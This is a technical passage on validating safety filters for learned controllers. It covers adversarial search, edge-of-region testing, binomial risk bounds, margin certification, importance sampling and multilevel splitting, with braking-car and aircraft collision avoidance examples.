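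The same check works for any search. The engineer can deliberately weaken the filter, such as by removing its margin or making its model overestimate the braking force, and run the search with the planned budget. Finding no failures in the real filter means very little if the search misses this planted fault, and is somewhat more reassuring if the search finds it, at least for faults of that kind. Using several search methods with different weaknesses also helps. Random sampling should be one of them, because it sometimes finds failures that more sophisticated methods miss.

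### Why the find rate is not a failure rate

The search made 2,000 attempts at each of 100 situations, steering them towards a failure, and counted a situation if any attempt ended in a near collision. It counted 18, but that is not an 18% failure rate for ACAS X. With more computing time, the search found more near collisions for the same aircraft and system. In a random simulation of almost 6 million encounters, a later version had a near collision in about 0.017% of them, roughly a thousandth of the search's rate. Most of that gap comes from what the two rates count, although the versions also differ.

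A find rate can still be useful for comparing two versions of a filter under the same search and budget, but a lower rate may only mean that the new version's failures are harder for that algorithm to find. To estimate how often a filter fails, evaluators need to either run episodes with randomly drawn disturbances or use importance sampling, which corrects for how strongly the search favoured dangerous ones.

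## Testing at the edge of the permitted region

An episode that starts from an ordinary state may take a long time to get near the edge of the permitted region, or may never get there. An engineer can instead start episodes close to the edge and choose proposed actions that push the system toward it. This finds failures quickly, though some of them occur in states the system would never reach in use.

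### Starting episodes near the edge

Random sampling is wasteful because the permitted region can be a tiny fraction of the possible states. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) trained a barrier function for a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum, a system with ten state variables. In one training run, the permitted region filled about 0.02% of the range of possible states, so only about one random state in 5,000 would have landed inside it.

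The sampler takes a random state inside the permitted region, draws a second state nearby, and checks whether the line between them crosses the region's edge. If it does, the sampler keeps the crossing point.

Another way to get there is projection, which moves any state in small steps that reduce $|h|$ until $h$ is close to zero. The result depends on the units of the state variables. For example, the car that drives towards a wall has $h = d - v^2/12$ and might start 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s. One extra metre per second adds about 3.3 m of stopping distance, so the projection mostly changes the speed and ends at about 26 m/s and 58 m from the wall. If the car cannot drive that fast, the state is useless. Keeping the speed fixed and moving the car to 33.3 m from the wall avoids this problem.

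The engineer can also start new episodes from near-active steps of earlier closed-loop episodes, with different proposals and disturbances. At each of these steps, the simulator has to save everything that affects the next step, such as commands still in a delay buffer and the filter's previous solution. These states are certainly reachable, but they cover only the parts of the edge that earlier policies visited.

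Starting a test at $h = 0$ can make a filter with a margin look less safe than it is. At 8 m/s, $h = 0$ means the car is 5.3 m from the wall. Its true brakes need 6.4 m to stop it, so it crashes. But with its 3 m margin, the filter would have started braking 8.3 m from the wall, and the car would have stopped 1.9 m short. A test of this filter should therefore start at $h = 3$ m. States with $h = 0$ are still useful for testing the barrier function itself.

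A violation is already unavoidable from some states near the edge, and *FAITH* reports tests that start in those states separately. Without this separation, unavoidable failures can hide the filter's mistakes. In a simple simulation of a moving mass, the filter had no violations from starts where safety was possible. For the other starts, the study measured peak harm, meaning how far the system went past the limit.

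### Searching for the hardest edge state

At the edge, the system stays inside only if some available action stops $h$ from falling. For each edge state $x$, the engineer can calculate the best rate of change that the actuators allow:

$$m(x) = \max_{u \in U} \dot{h}(x,u).$$

If $m(x)$ is negative, every available action takes the system out of the permitted region. An optimizer can therefore search the edge of the region for the state with the lowest $m(x)$.

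Liu and colleagues do this for systems in which the action affects the rate of change linearly. The best action is then always at a corner of the actuators' range, so they only have to compare the corners. Their search starts from 500 edge states, half new and half left over from the previous search. It moves each state 20 small steps along the edge in the direction that makes the condition harder to meet, and projects the state back onto the edge after each step.

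For the car with deceleration $a$, the rate of change is

$$\dot{h} = -v + \frac{v\,a}{6}.$$

The filter's model assumes the brakes can reach 6 m/s², so $m = 0$ at every speed. Every edge state barely passes, and no search that uses this model can find a failure. The true brakes reach only 5 m/s². With that limit, $m = -v/6$, and the search moves directly to the highest speed allowed. An edge search must use a more accurate simulator than the filter's model, or at least vary the model's parameters.

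States with the same $h$ can differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving past a nearby obstacle, where only a strong push would cause a collision. The paper proposes measuring the least total disturbance that would cause a failure while a fixed fallback controller is in charge.

A simpler version of this measure works for the car. When the filter starts to brake, $h$ is 3 m at any speed. The car then crashes if its brakes fall short of the modelled 6 m/s² by more than 1.2 m/s² at 12 m/s, 0.5 m/s² at 20 m/s, or 0.23 m/s² at 30 m/s. If there is time for only a few edge tests, they should be at high speed.

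### Counterexample search for learned barriers

When the barrier function is a neural network, the same search can also repair it. Liu and colleagues alternate between two programs. One looks for edge states that violate the condition, and the other adjusts the network to remove the violations, for example by shrinking the permitted region to exclude those states. Working on many states at once matters because a change that fixes one can break another. Training never finished when they used one violating state at a time, but took less than two hours with 50.

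They compared the result with a barrier function of a standard hand-designed form, whose parameters they had tuned for the same objective:

| | Learned barrier | Hand-designed barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Random edge states that meet the condition | 99.0% | 78.7% |
| Runs that stayed inside after reaching the edge | 99.0–99.6% | 78.7–80.3% |
| Worst violation that a longer search found | 15.2 | 29.5 |

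The ranges in the second row cover three controllers run with the filter, including an aggressive one. The share of good edge states predicted the closed-loop result well. But the learned barrier's worst violation was almost nine times its average, so the remaining 1% of edge states includes some very bad ones. These are rare in a random sample, but a policy that earns more reward there could visit them often. The study assumes a perfectly known model and no disturbances, so a real quadrotor may do worse.

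A search by small steps can miss violations. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a verification algorithm instead. Each counterexample it finds goes into the training set, and the cycle repeats until the barrier passes or time runs out. A pass means the barrier holds at every state, within a small numerical tolerance, but running out of time does not prove that no valid barrier exists.

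*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids the cycle. During training, it bounds the network's output over whole sets of states and encloses the entire edge instead of sampling it. Once the training loss is zero, the barrier is valid. Both methods' proofs apply only to the model, so a verified barrier still needs closed-loop tests.

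### A policy trained to cause a failure

To test the filter against any policy, the engineer can train one whose only aim is to make the system fail. The filter stays frozen and acts as part of the environment, as it does when a task policy trains through it. The reward for an episode is

$$R = -\min_t h(x_t),$$

so the policy earns most when the system goes furthest outside the permitted region. It controls only the proposed actions, and each of them passes through the filter. If the start was savable and the disturbances were within the design limits, any failure is the filter's fault.

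In the wall example, this adversarial policy would behave much like the one rewarded for speed, since both keep accelerating until the filter intervenes. But the adversary would also take the longest possible run-up and ignore a speed limit that exists only in the task reward. A crash in a single episode would disprove the claim that the filter works with every policy.

The engineer cannot infer from that crash how often the real car will fail, which depends on the policy that will drive it. Estimating that rate requires episodes run with the task policy. But a clean record with a cautious task policy does not show that the filter will be safe with a different policy.

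Action aliasing can make the adversary hard to train, especially near the edge, where the filter intervenes most. Starting its episodes near the edge helps, as does using a gradient-free search method. An alternative that takes less work is to save copies of many task policies at different stages of training and run them all behind the filter. The half-trained copies are useful because they propose actions that no finished policy would.

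Competitive games fall between the two kinds of test, because the opponent is trying to win and may force a mistake to do so. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two simulated four-legged robots race for each other's touchdown line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The filter had trained against a worst-case opponent. Policies that had trained through the filter stayed safe in 90% of games, while four other sets of policies that received it only for the games stayed safe in 84% to 92%. Win rates differed much more, at 77% for the policies trained through the filter and 41% to 54% for the others.

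The researchers also tested a real robot against a human. With the filter, the robot was safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. One policy without a filter was safe in all ten of its defending trials, but it never stopped the human from scoring. It wandered across the field without engaging, so those trials are almost no evidence that the policy is safe.

### Filters trained against an adversary

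Some filters are trained against an adversary. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a controller solely to keep the system safe, together with an adversary that chooses the disturbances. A third network, the critic, estimates how close to failure the system will come. The adversary gets more updates than the controller so that it keeps up with the controller's changes. The controller also trains against earlier adversaries, which stops it from adapting to just one. After training, the controller becomes the filter's fallback.

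The test system was a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a computer to calculate the true worst-case disturbance on a grid of 91 million cells. Of the states where the fallback fails against the true worst case, 12% appeared safe when the learned adversary chose the disturbances. A filter that relies on this adversary will therefore sometimes allow an action it should block.

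Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac built three filters from the same training and tested them against the true worst case. The first relied on the critic alone and kept the car safe in 94% of episodes. The second simulated the fallback against the learned adversary and kept it safe in 99%. The third checked the fallback against every disturbance within the limits, 50 steps ahead, and kept it safe in 100%. This third filter comes with a proof, but it intervened more often than necessary.

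This comparison used 395 starting states from which the fallback could survive the worst case but the task controller could not. Every failure was therefore avoidable, which makes this a good test of the filters' decisions. It does not measure the quality of the fallback, which failed from about 10% of the states from which an optimal controller could have survived.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, apply the approach to four-legged robots with 36 state variables, where nobody can calculate the true worst case. Before accepting a proposed action, their filter simulates one match between the fallback and the learned adversary. To test the finished filters, they trained a new adversary against each one. The adversaries pushed the simulated robot's body, with forces inside the range that the filters were designed for. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes without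 a fall:

| Source of the forces | Gameplay filter | Critic-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 86% |
| Random, always at the limit | 89% | 86% |
| Adversary trained against the critic-based filter | 45% | 44% |
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

With random forces, both filters look good, and the critic-based one is slightly ahead in one test. A trained adversary defeats the gameplay filter almost every time, even though the filter was designed for worst-case forces. The 3% may also reflect starting states that no filter could have saved against the worst forces.

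The critic-based filter survived 44% of episodes against the adversary trained against it but only 10% against the other adversary, so the first adversary had evidently not found the best attack. Anyone who trains several adversaries should run each one against every filter, which takes very little extra work.

The gameplay filter did much better in real tests. When people tugged at a walking robot that was using the filter, the robot withstood 33 of 35 tugs that were within about 10% of the design limit. But each run included several tugs, some of them stronger, and three of ten runs ended in a fall, compared with all ten runs without a filter.

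*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the learned safety estimate as the barrier function. In theory, this gives the largest region that can be kept safe against every allowed disturbance. They tested it and two simpler barriers on an inverted pendulum. For each filter, they froze its decisions, calculated the most harmful response to them, and started 20 runs near the edge of that filter's own region. All three filters passed every run.

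One of the simpler barriers got a perfect score even though its derivation ignored the motor's torque limit. It allows a tilt of at most 17°, while failure begins at 60°. At 17°, countering gravity and the worst disturbance together takes less than 40% of the motor's maximum torque. A filter with a small permitted region can more easily keep the system from crossing the edge, so results from edge tests are hard to compare without knowing the size of each region.

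Oh and colleagues then ran 50 trials with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk while an adversary pushed it. Their filter kept it safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% for a filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment and 16% for the task controller alone. The comparison favours their filter, because the adversary in the test was the same network that the filter uses to predict disturbances. *MAGICS* (2024) proves only that this kind of training reaches a local optimum, so a very different pattern of forces could still make the robot fail. A newly trained adversary would have been a harder test, and the gameplay results suggest that the difference could be large.

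### Can the system reach the failing states?

The main objection to edge testing is that many of the states it finds never occur in use. A search can combine any position with any speed and heading, but a real system has to reach each state from an earlier one. *ISAACS* drew its starting states from a range that included a car pointing straight at the side of the road. If engineers widen the margin for every failure in such states, the filter becomes slow and restrictive for no benefit.

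A failed edge test may involve a state that the system cannot reach, which is a good reason not to report the share of failed tests as a failure rate. The failures are still worth investigating, because the engineer can check whether the system could reach those states. The most direct way is to start from real starting states and train a policy, behind the filter, to reach the failing state. If the policy succeeds, the recorded episode proves that the state is reachable, but if it fails, the search may have been too weak. Physical limits, such as a top speed that the motor cannot exceed, give a firmer answer.

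The simulator also has to be reliable in the failing state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a filter inside a learned simulator and ends an episode as soon as the next state is too different from the training data. An edge search in a learned simulator needs a similar rule, or it will report failures caused by the simulator's errors.

**The check for the braking car.** Suppose the car starts at rest, accelerates at 3 m/s², and keeps accelerating until the filter brakes. To reach speed $v$ it needs $v^2/6$ metres. The filter then starts to brake $v^2/12 + 3$ metres from the wall. The car must therefore have started at a distance of

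$$D = \frac{v^2}{6} + \frac{v^2}{12} + 3 = \frac{v^2}{4} + 3.$$

| Speed when the filter brakes | Distance to the wall at that moment | Distance the true brakes need | Result | Starting distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 8.3 m | 6.4 m | stops 1.9 m short | 19 m |
| 12 m/s | 15.0 m | 14.4 m | stops 0.6 m short | 39 m |
| 16 m/s | 24.3 m | 25.6 m | hits at 3.6 m/s | 67 m |
| 20 m/s | 36.3 m | 40.0 m | hits at 6.1 m/s | 103 m |
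| 30 m/s | 78.0 m | 90.0 m | hits at 11 m/s | 228 m |

The crashes begin at 13.4 m/s, a speed the car can reach only if it starts at least 48 m from the wall. In a yard where the car never starts more than 40 m from a wall, every failure in the table is unreachable, and the objection is correct. On a 110 m track, the crash at 20 m/s is reachable but the one at 30 m/s is not. The car can reach at most about 20.7 m/s on that track, so the filter needs a margin of only 7.1 m, rather than the 15 m it would need to cover 30 m/s.

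The likelihood of each failing state also matters. If 2% of trips start more than 48 m from the wall, at most 2% of trips can end in this kind of crash, however many failing edge states the search finds. Adaptive stress testing accounts for likelihood during the search, but these likelihoods come from current use, and a new policy can change them.

In a yard with a starting distance of 80 m, a gentle policy that accelerates at 1 m/s² reaches 11.5 m/s before the filter brakes, and the car stops 0.8 m short of the wall every time. Its test episodes contain no crash, so the failing states at 16 m/s and above look irrelevant. A later policy, trained longer on the same reward for speed, learns to accelerate at 3 m/s². With the same filter, car and yard, it reaches 17.5 m/s and hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h).

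It therefore makes sense to judge reachability by what the filter permits, not by what the current policy does. An engineer can drop a failing state if physical limits rule it out. If only the current policy's behavior keeps the car away from it, the failure belongs on a list of known faults, with a note that any new policy may trigger it. In the yard, a 13 m/s speed limiter would keep every policy from reaching the failing states, as long as the policy cannot switch the limiter off.

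## From test episodes to a bound on the risk of failure

Searches and edge tests can show that a failure is possible. To find out how often it will happen, the engineer draws starting states and disturbances at random from the conditions expected in use, runs the frozen policy and filter, and counts the unsafe episodes. The risk is the probability that such an episode contains the unsafe event. The count gives an upper bound on the risk, however wrong the filter's model is.

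### Why to count episodes

Steps within an episode depend on each other. A car that enters a bend too fast may be unsafe for fifty steps in a row, all for the same reason. A test with 100 episodes of 1,000 steps therefore contains 100,000 steps but only 100 independent observations.

A guarantee built up from single steps also needs many calibration scores. For a 500-step episode, a conformal margin needs 9,999 scores with one constraint and 79,999 with the eight constraints of the CartPole filter that Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested. With fewer scores, the margin is infinite. Counting whole episodes avoids this problem because each episode is either safe or unsafe, however its steps depend on each other.

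The episodes have to be independent. In simulation, a full reset and a new random seed are enough. On hardware, batteries drain and motors heat up, so ten flights on one charge are not independent.

### The binomial test

If the risk is $r$ and the engineer runs $n$ independent episodes, the number of unsafe ones follows a binomial distribution. To show that the risk is below a limit $\alpha$, the engineer counts the unsafe episodes, $k$, and computes how likely a count this low would be if the risk were exactly $\alpha$:

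$$p = \Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le k\bigr) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The system passes if $p \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a system whose risk is $\alpha$ or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

With no unsafe episodes, the sum has only one term and the condition becomes $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or

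$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% limit this gives 58.4, so the engineer needs 59 clean episodes. Each failure that the plan allows makes the test longer:

| Risk to rule out, at 95% confidence | Episodes with no failure | Episodes with one failure | Episodes with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

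The number of clean episodes needed to rule out a given risk of failure is roughly 3 divided by that risk, so ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million episodes. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's main comparison used 50 undisturbed episodes per policy, and 50 clean episodes rule out only risks above 5.8%.

The shortest test is often a poor choice because good systems fail it too. A system with a true risk of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 episodes. The 5% limit allows up to 1 failure in 100 episodes, 4 in 200 and 8 in 300. With 300 episodes, the system with a 1% risk passes more than 99% of the time, but one with a 3% risk passes only about 45% of the time. The engineer should therefore estimate the risk from a small pilot run, use that estimate to choose $n$, and run the test itself on fresh episodes.

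The engineer must also fix the number of episodes $n$ in advance. Suppose the plan is to run 59 episodes and pass the system if none fail, but one fails and the engineer continues to 93 because one failure in 93 also passes. Either rule alone would pass a system with a 5% risk less than 5% of the time, but using them together passes it about 7.5% of the time. Allowing further extensions raises this probability.

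*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* describes the same evidence with a probability distribution. By its theorem, after $N$ episodes with $k$ failures, the probability of a safe episode follows $\text{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$, which has a mean of $(N-k)/(N+1)$. In the study, a simulated car had to overtake another on a two-way road, and a filter that combined five learned safety estimates failed in 2 of 50 trials. The distribution is then $\text{Beta}(48, 3)$, which has a mean of 94%. The 95% upper bound on the risk of failure is about 12%, three times the observed rate of 4%.

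This bound always equals the one from the binomial test, because

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1) \le 1-\alpha\bigr) = \Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(N,\alpha) \le k\bigr).$$

The paper's proof uses conformal prediction and sets the miss rate to $(k+1)/(N+1)$ after counting the failures, although the standard theorem requires choosing the rate in advance. The upper bound is still valid because the binomial test gives the same number without setting a rate after the count. The Beta distribution is mainly useful for plotting how the uncertainty shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

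### Certifying a margin

Widening the filter's margin and retesting after each failure raises the chance that a system passes by luck. If an engineer tests six margins, all slightly too risky, and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is up to $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron avoid this by fixing the order of the tests. They multiply the calibrated margin by a scale $\kappa$ and decide on the following before collecting any test data:

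- the acceptable risk $\alpha$ and error probability $\delta$ (both 5% in their experiments)
- the number of episodes per scale (300)
- the scales and their order (8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0)

They then run 300 fresh episodes with the largest margin and apply the binomial test. If the system passes, they repeat the test at the next scale with another 300 fresh episodes. They stop at the first scale that fails and certify the last one that passed. If the system fails with the largest margin, they issue no certificate.

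The probability of certifying a margin whose risk exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$, however many scales are on the list. The procedure stops at the first scale where the system fails, so it can certify such a margin only if the system passes at the first scale whose risk exceeds $\alpha$. The episodes at that scale are new, so the chance of passing there is at most $\delta$.

A wider margin is not always safer, and the argument does not assume that it is. In the overtaking study, more cautious switching thresholds did not steadily reduce violations. One likely reason is that the fallback controller took over in states it had rarely encountered in training, although results from 50 trials per setting are also noisy. Testing each margin in its own closed loop also solves the circular problem from calibration, where changing the margin changes the states on which it has to work.

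Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron trained 80 policies with a filter and certified 68 of them. They then ran another 200 episodes with each certified policy, and the worst policy was unsafe in 4.0% of its 200. This check is useful because $\delta$ applies to each policy separately, so up to 4 wrong certificates among the 80 policies would not have been surprising.

All 12 policies without a certificate were trained with PPO on quadrotor tasks. The five on the 2D path-following task were unsafe in about 7% of episodes, so the test correctly rejected them. The other seven came from the 3D tasks, where the average risk was about 3%. That is below the limit, but too close to it for 300 episodes to reliably show that the risk is acceptable.

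The method also works with policies that trained without a filter. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested 120 of them, first alone and then with a filter added:

| How the policy was trained | Certified without a filter | Certified with a filter added |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with no safety term | 12 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| SAC with a fixed penalty for violations | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| SAC with a penalty weight that adjusts during training | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
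| All | 78 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

Adding the filter helped most where nothing in the policy itself favored safe behavior. It also gave the engineer a setting to adjust, whereas an unfiltered policy that fails must be retrained.

**Lost return on the running robots.** With the filter's deployed margin, 80% of Walker episodes were unsafe. With the certified margins, which were two to four times as wide, 0.1% were unsafe, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318. On HalfCheetah, the average return fell from 2,710 to 1,878. The certified robots are safe largely because they move slowly. For SAC policies with no safety term, adding a filter cut the average return on the two running tasks from 7,267 to 543. A robot that stood still would pass the same safety test, which is another reason to set a minimum return.

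On most quadrotor and CartPole tasks, the SAC policies passed even with no margin (scale 0), and they lost no return. Few of their steps were near-active, so the margin made little difference.

On CartPole, every policy failed at the first scale, which was eight times the calibrated margin. With a margin that wide, no action can satisfy all the constraints at once, so the procedure stopped before it reached the margins that worked. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then fixed a second order for testing the scales, 1, 0.5 and 0, and ran it on fresh episodes. All ten SAC and all ten PPO policies passed.

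They chose the second order only after the first had failed, so the two attempts together have an error probability of up to $2\delta$, or 10%. An engineer who expects to need a second order can test each order at $\delta/2$. It also helps to run a few trial episodes at the largest margin beforehand, with seeds that the certification will not use, to check that the filter can satisfy its constraints.

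**A certificate averages over the test conditions.** The procedure also works if the disturbance is chosen separately for each episode. When episodes were randomly assigned normal conditions or one of five disturbances, 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed, and the certified ones were unsafe in at most 4.0% of further episodes. But on the 3D tasks, up to 16% of episodes were unsafe when the disturbance was a quadrotor 5% heavier than normal. If a particular condition matters, such as a full payload, it needs a separate certificate. Each certificate also covers only one fixed combination of policy and filter, and only the constraints that the filter protects.

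### Importance sampling

The binomial test becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Even without a formal bound, estimating a risk $r$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/r$ random episodes, or ten million for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. The engineer draws episodes from a proposal distribution $q$ under which failures are common. Each failure then counts with a weight, which is its probability under the real distribution $p$ divided by its probability under $q$. For $N$ episodes $\tau_i$, the estimate is

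$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \text{ is a failure}\}.$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

The car that drives at 20 m/s towards a wall, with a filter that starts braking 36.3 m away, crashes if its brakes deliver less than about 5.5 m/s². If the deceleration varies from trip to trip with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.125 m/s², a crash requires braking almost four standard deviations below average. This has a probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1 in 27,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would most likely include no crash.

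Now let the proposal have the same spread but a mean of 5.5 m/s², so that about half the episodes end in a crash. Dividing the two normal densities gives the weight of an episode with deceleration $a$:

$$w(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-6)^2 - (a-5.5)^2}{2 \cdot 0.125^2}\right) = e^{-32\,(5.75 - a)}.$$

A crash at 5.5 m/s² has a weight of 0.00034, and one at 5.4 m/s² has a weight of 0.000014. Adding up the weights of the crashes in 1,000 episodes and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need around six million episodes to be as precise.

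The example is easy because only one number varies. In a long episode, the weight is a product with one factor for each step's disturbance. Designing a good proposal is the hard part of the method, because a poor one gives a few episodes enormous weights.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the disturbances at their real probabilities and reuses the episodes that come closest to failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels. The engineer defines a measure of progress towards failure and divides it into levels. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the simulator saves its complete state. New runs then start from the saved states with new random disturbances. If $M$ runs start at each level and $S_k$ of them reach the one after it, the estimate is

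$$\hat{r} = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{S_k}{M}.$$

Suppose a drone flies beside a wall in gusty wind, with levels at 4 m, 2 m, 1 m and contact. The engineer starts 1,000 runs at each stage. In the first stage, 100 runs come within 4 m. Of the 1,000 runs that start from those states, 60 come within 2 m. In the next stage 50 come within 1 m, and in the last one 40 hit the wall. The estimated risk is

$$0.1 \times 0.06 \times 0.05 \times 0.04 = 1.2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

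Ordinary sampling would produce about one crash per 83,000 episodes. Here, 4,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 26% of its value, if the runs at each stage are independent. In practice they are not quite independent, because many start from the same few saved states.

The levels should divide the problem into steps of similar difficulty, but such levels are hard to choose in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version that sets each level using the results so far, typically by keeping the fixed share of runs that have come closest to failure.

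Splitting works only if randomness continues during the episode. It would be useless for the car in the previous example. The car's braking strength is fixed from the start, so every copy of a run would end the same way.

### When failures have several causes

An estimate can be precise and still leave out most of the risk. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the car's trips starts with a dead distance sensor, and the car then always crashes. This adds $10^{-4}$ to the risk, almost three times as much as the weak brakes add. The proposal above changes only the brakes, so the chance of seeing a dead sensor in 1,000 episodes is less than 10%. The engineer will usually get an estimate of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 7%, while the true risk is about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Splitting has the same weakness, because later runs can't inherit a sensor fault that never occurred in the initial runs.

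If the engineer knows about the fault, they can simulate trips with a dead sensor separately and multiply the crash rate on those trips by 1 in 10,000. They can't do this for causes that nobody has thought of, so a set of ordinary random episodes is still worth running. The binomial bound from those episodes covers every cause that the simulator can produce. With 2,995 episodes without a crash, the engineer can rule out a total risk above 0.1%, even if the more precise estimate missed something.

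*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports an experiment in which a controller balances an inverted pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method, which refits its proposal to the worst episodes so far, generated pushes in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, about what one would expect from missing one of two equally likely failures. The estimates varied very little across ten trials, so repeating the estimation would not have revealed the error.

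Delecki and colleagues use a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state. On the pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found both kinds of fall. They compared the methods on four systems with failure rates between 1 in 51,000 and 1 in 15,000, using 50,000 simulations per trial. The table shows the average error as a share of the true rate:

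| System | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" rates came from ten million random simulations, in which the pendulum failed only about 200 times. Its reference rate is therefore uncertain by about 7%, so the test cannot distinguish a 6% error from a smaller one. The method represents the disturbance at each state with a single bell-shaped distribution. If two very different disturbances in the same state both cause failures, the distribution has to spread out to cover both or miss one.

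**Bayesian safety validation.** When each simulation is slow, even 50,000 may be too many. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that predicts which inputs cause a failure. They choose new simulations where the model is uncertain, along the predicted boundary between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region. They then add up the real probabilities of all inputs that the model classifies as failures to estimate the probability of failure.

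They used this method to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The inputs were the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. After 999 simulations, 571 of them failures, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random simulations would have contained about six failures, so the method gave much more information about where the network fails. However, six failures in 999 random simulations would have given a valid 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, whereas the estimate from the fitted model has no such guarantee.

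Moss and colleagues compared ways of choosing simulations on a test problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 simulations each time. Sampling only along the predicted boundary gave an average error of 94%, because the search tends to concentrate on the first region it finds. Combining all three ways of choosing simulations reduced the error to under 4%. The experiments used one or two inputs, and a fine grid over the inputs is only practical with so few. A safety filter whose disturbances change at every step has hundreds of inputs, so the method better suits tests that a few numbers can describe, such as the speed and distance at which a car approaches a wall.

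Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They also warned that the estimated rate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances, which is better learned from flight data.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

For decades, aviation has used simulated episodes on a large scale to estimate the effect of safety systems, including TCAS and its successor ACAS X. Neither is a strict safety filter, because they only advise the pilot and do not change the executed action themselves.

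The episodes come from an encounter model, a probability model of how two aircraft fly when they are near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers built the encounter models behind ACAS X. The engineers collected nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted two linked models to them. The first gives the probabilities of the starting conditions, including how they depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. The second gives the probabilities of each change in flight from one moment to the next. Sampling from both creates a new encounter that resembles the recorded ones.

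Different kinds of traffic have separate models. When air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, their instructions make the two flight paths depend on each other, so the model for this traffic generates the paths together. The model for aircraft that fly by sight without a controller generates each path independently.

**Risk with and without the system.** Engineers simulate the encounters with and without the avoidance system and count near mid-air collisions. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Running a policy with the filter on and off gives the same comparison. Unlike the absolute risk, the ratio doesn't depend on how many encounters occur per flight hour, so errors in that rate don't affect it. It still depends on having the right mix of encounters.

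Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk about 8-fold when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold when both had it and both pilots followed its advice. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested version 7.1 of TCAS on 500,000 simulated encounters. With both pilots responding, the risk ratio was 1.59%, compared with 1.61% for version 7.0, which is again a reduction of about 62-fold. In some other combinations of equipment and pilot response, the risk was substantially lower with version 7.1 than with version 7.0.

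Samples of this size make ordinary random simulation practical even for fairly rare events. For example, if 1 in 5,000 encounters ended in a near collision, 500,000 encounters would contain about 100 near collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. For much rarer events, engineers use importance sampling, which draws encounters from a proposal distribution that makes dangerous ones more common.

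The 62-fold figure is based on the assumption that both pilots respond. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, notes that pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS is designed for them to, which reduces the system's benefit. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advice. A simulation of an advisory system therefore needs a realistic model of the people it advises. A filter that executes its own corrections does not depend on a pilot's response, although its actuators can also respond late or weakly.

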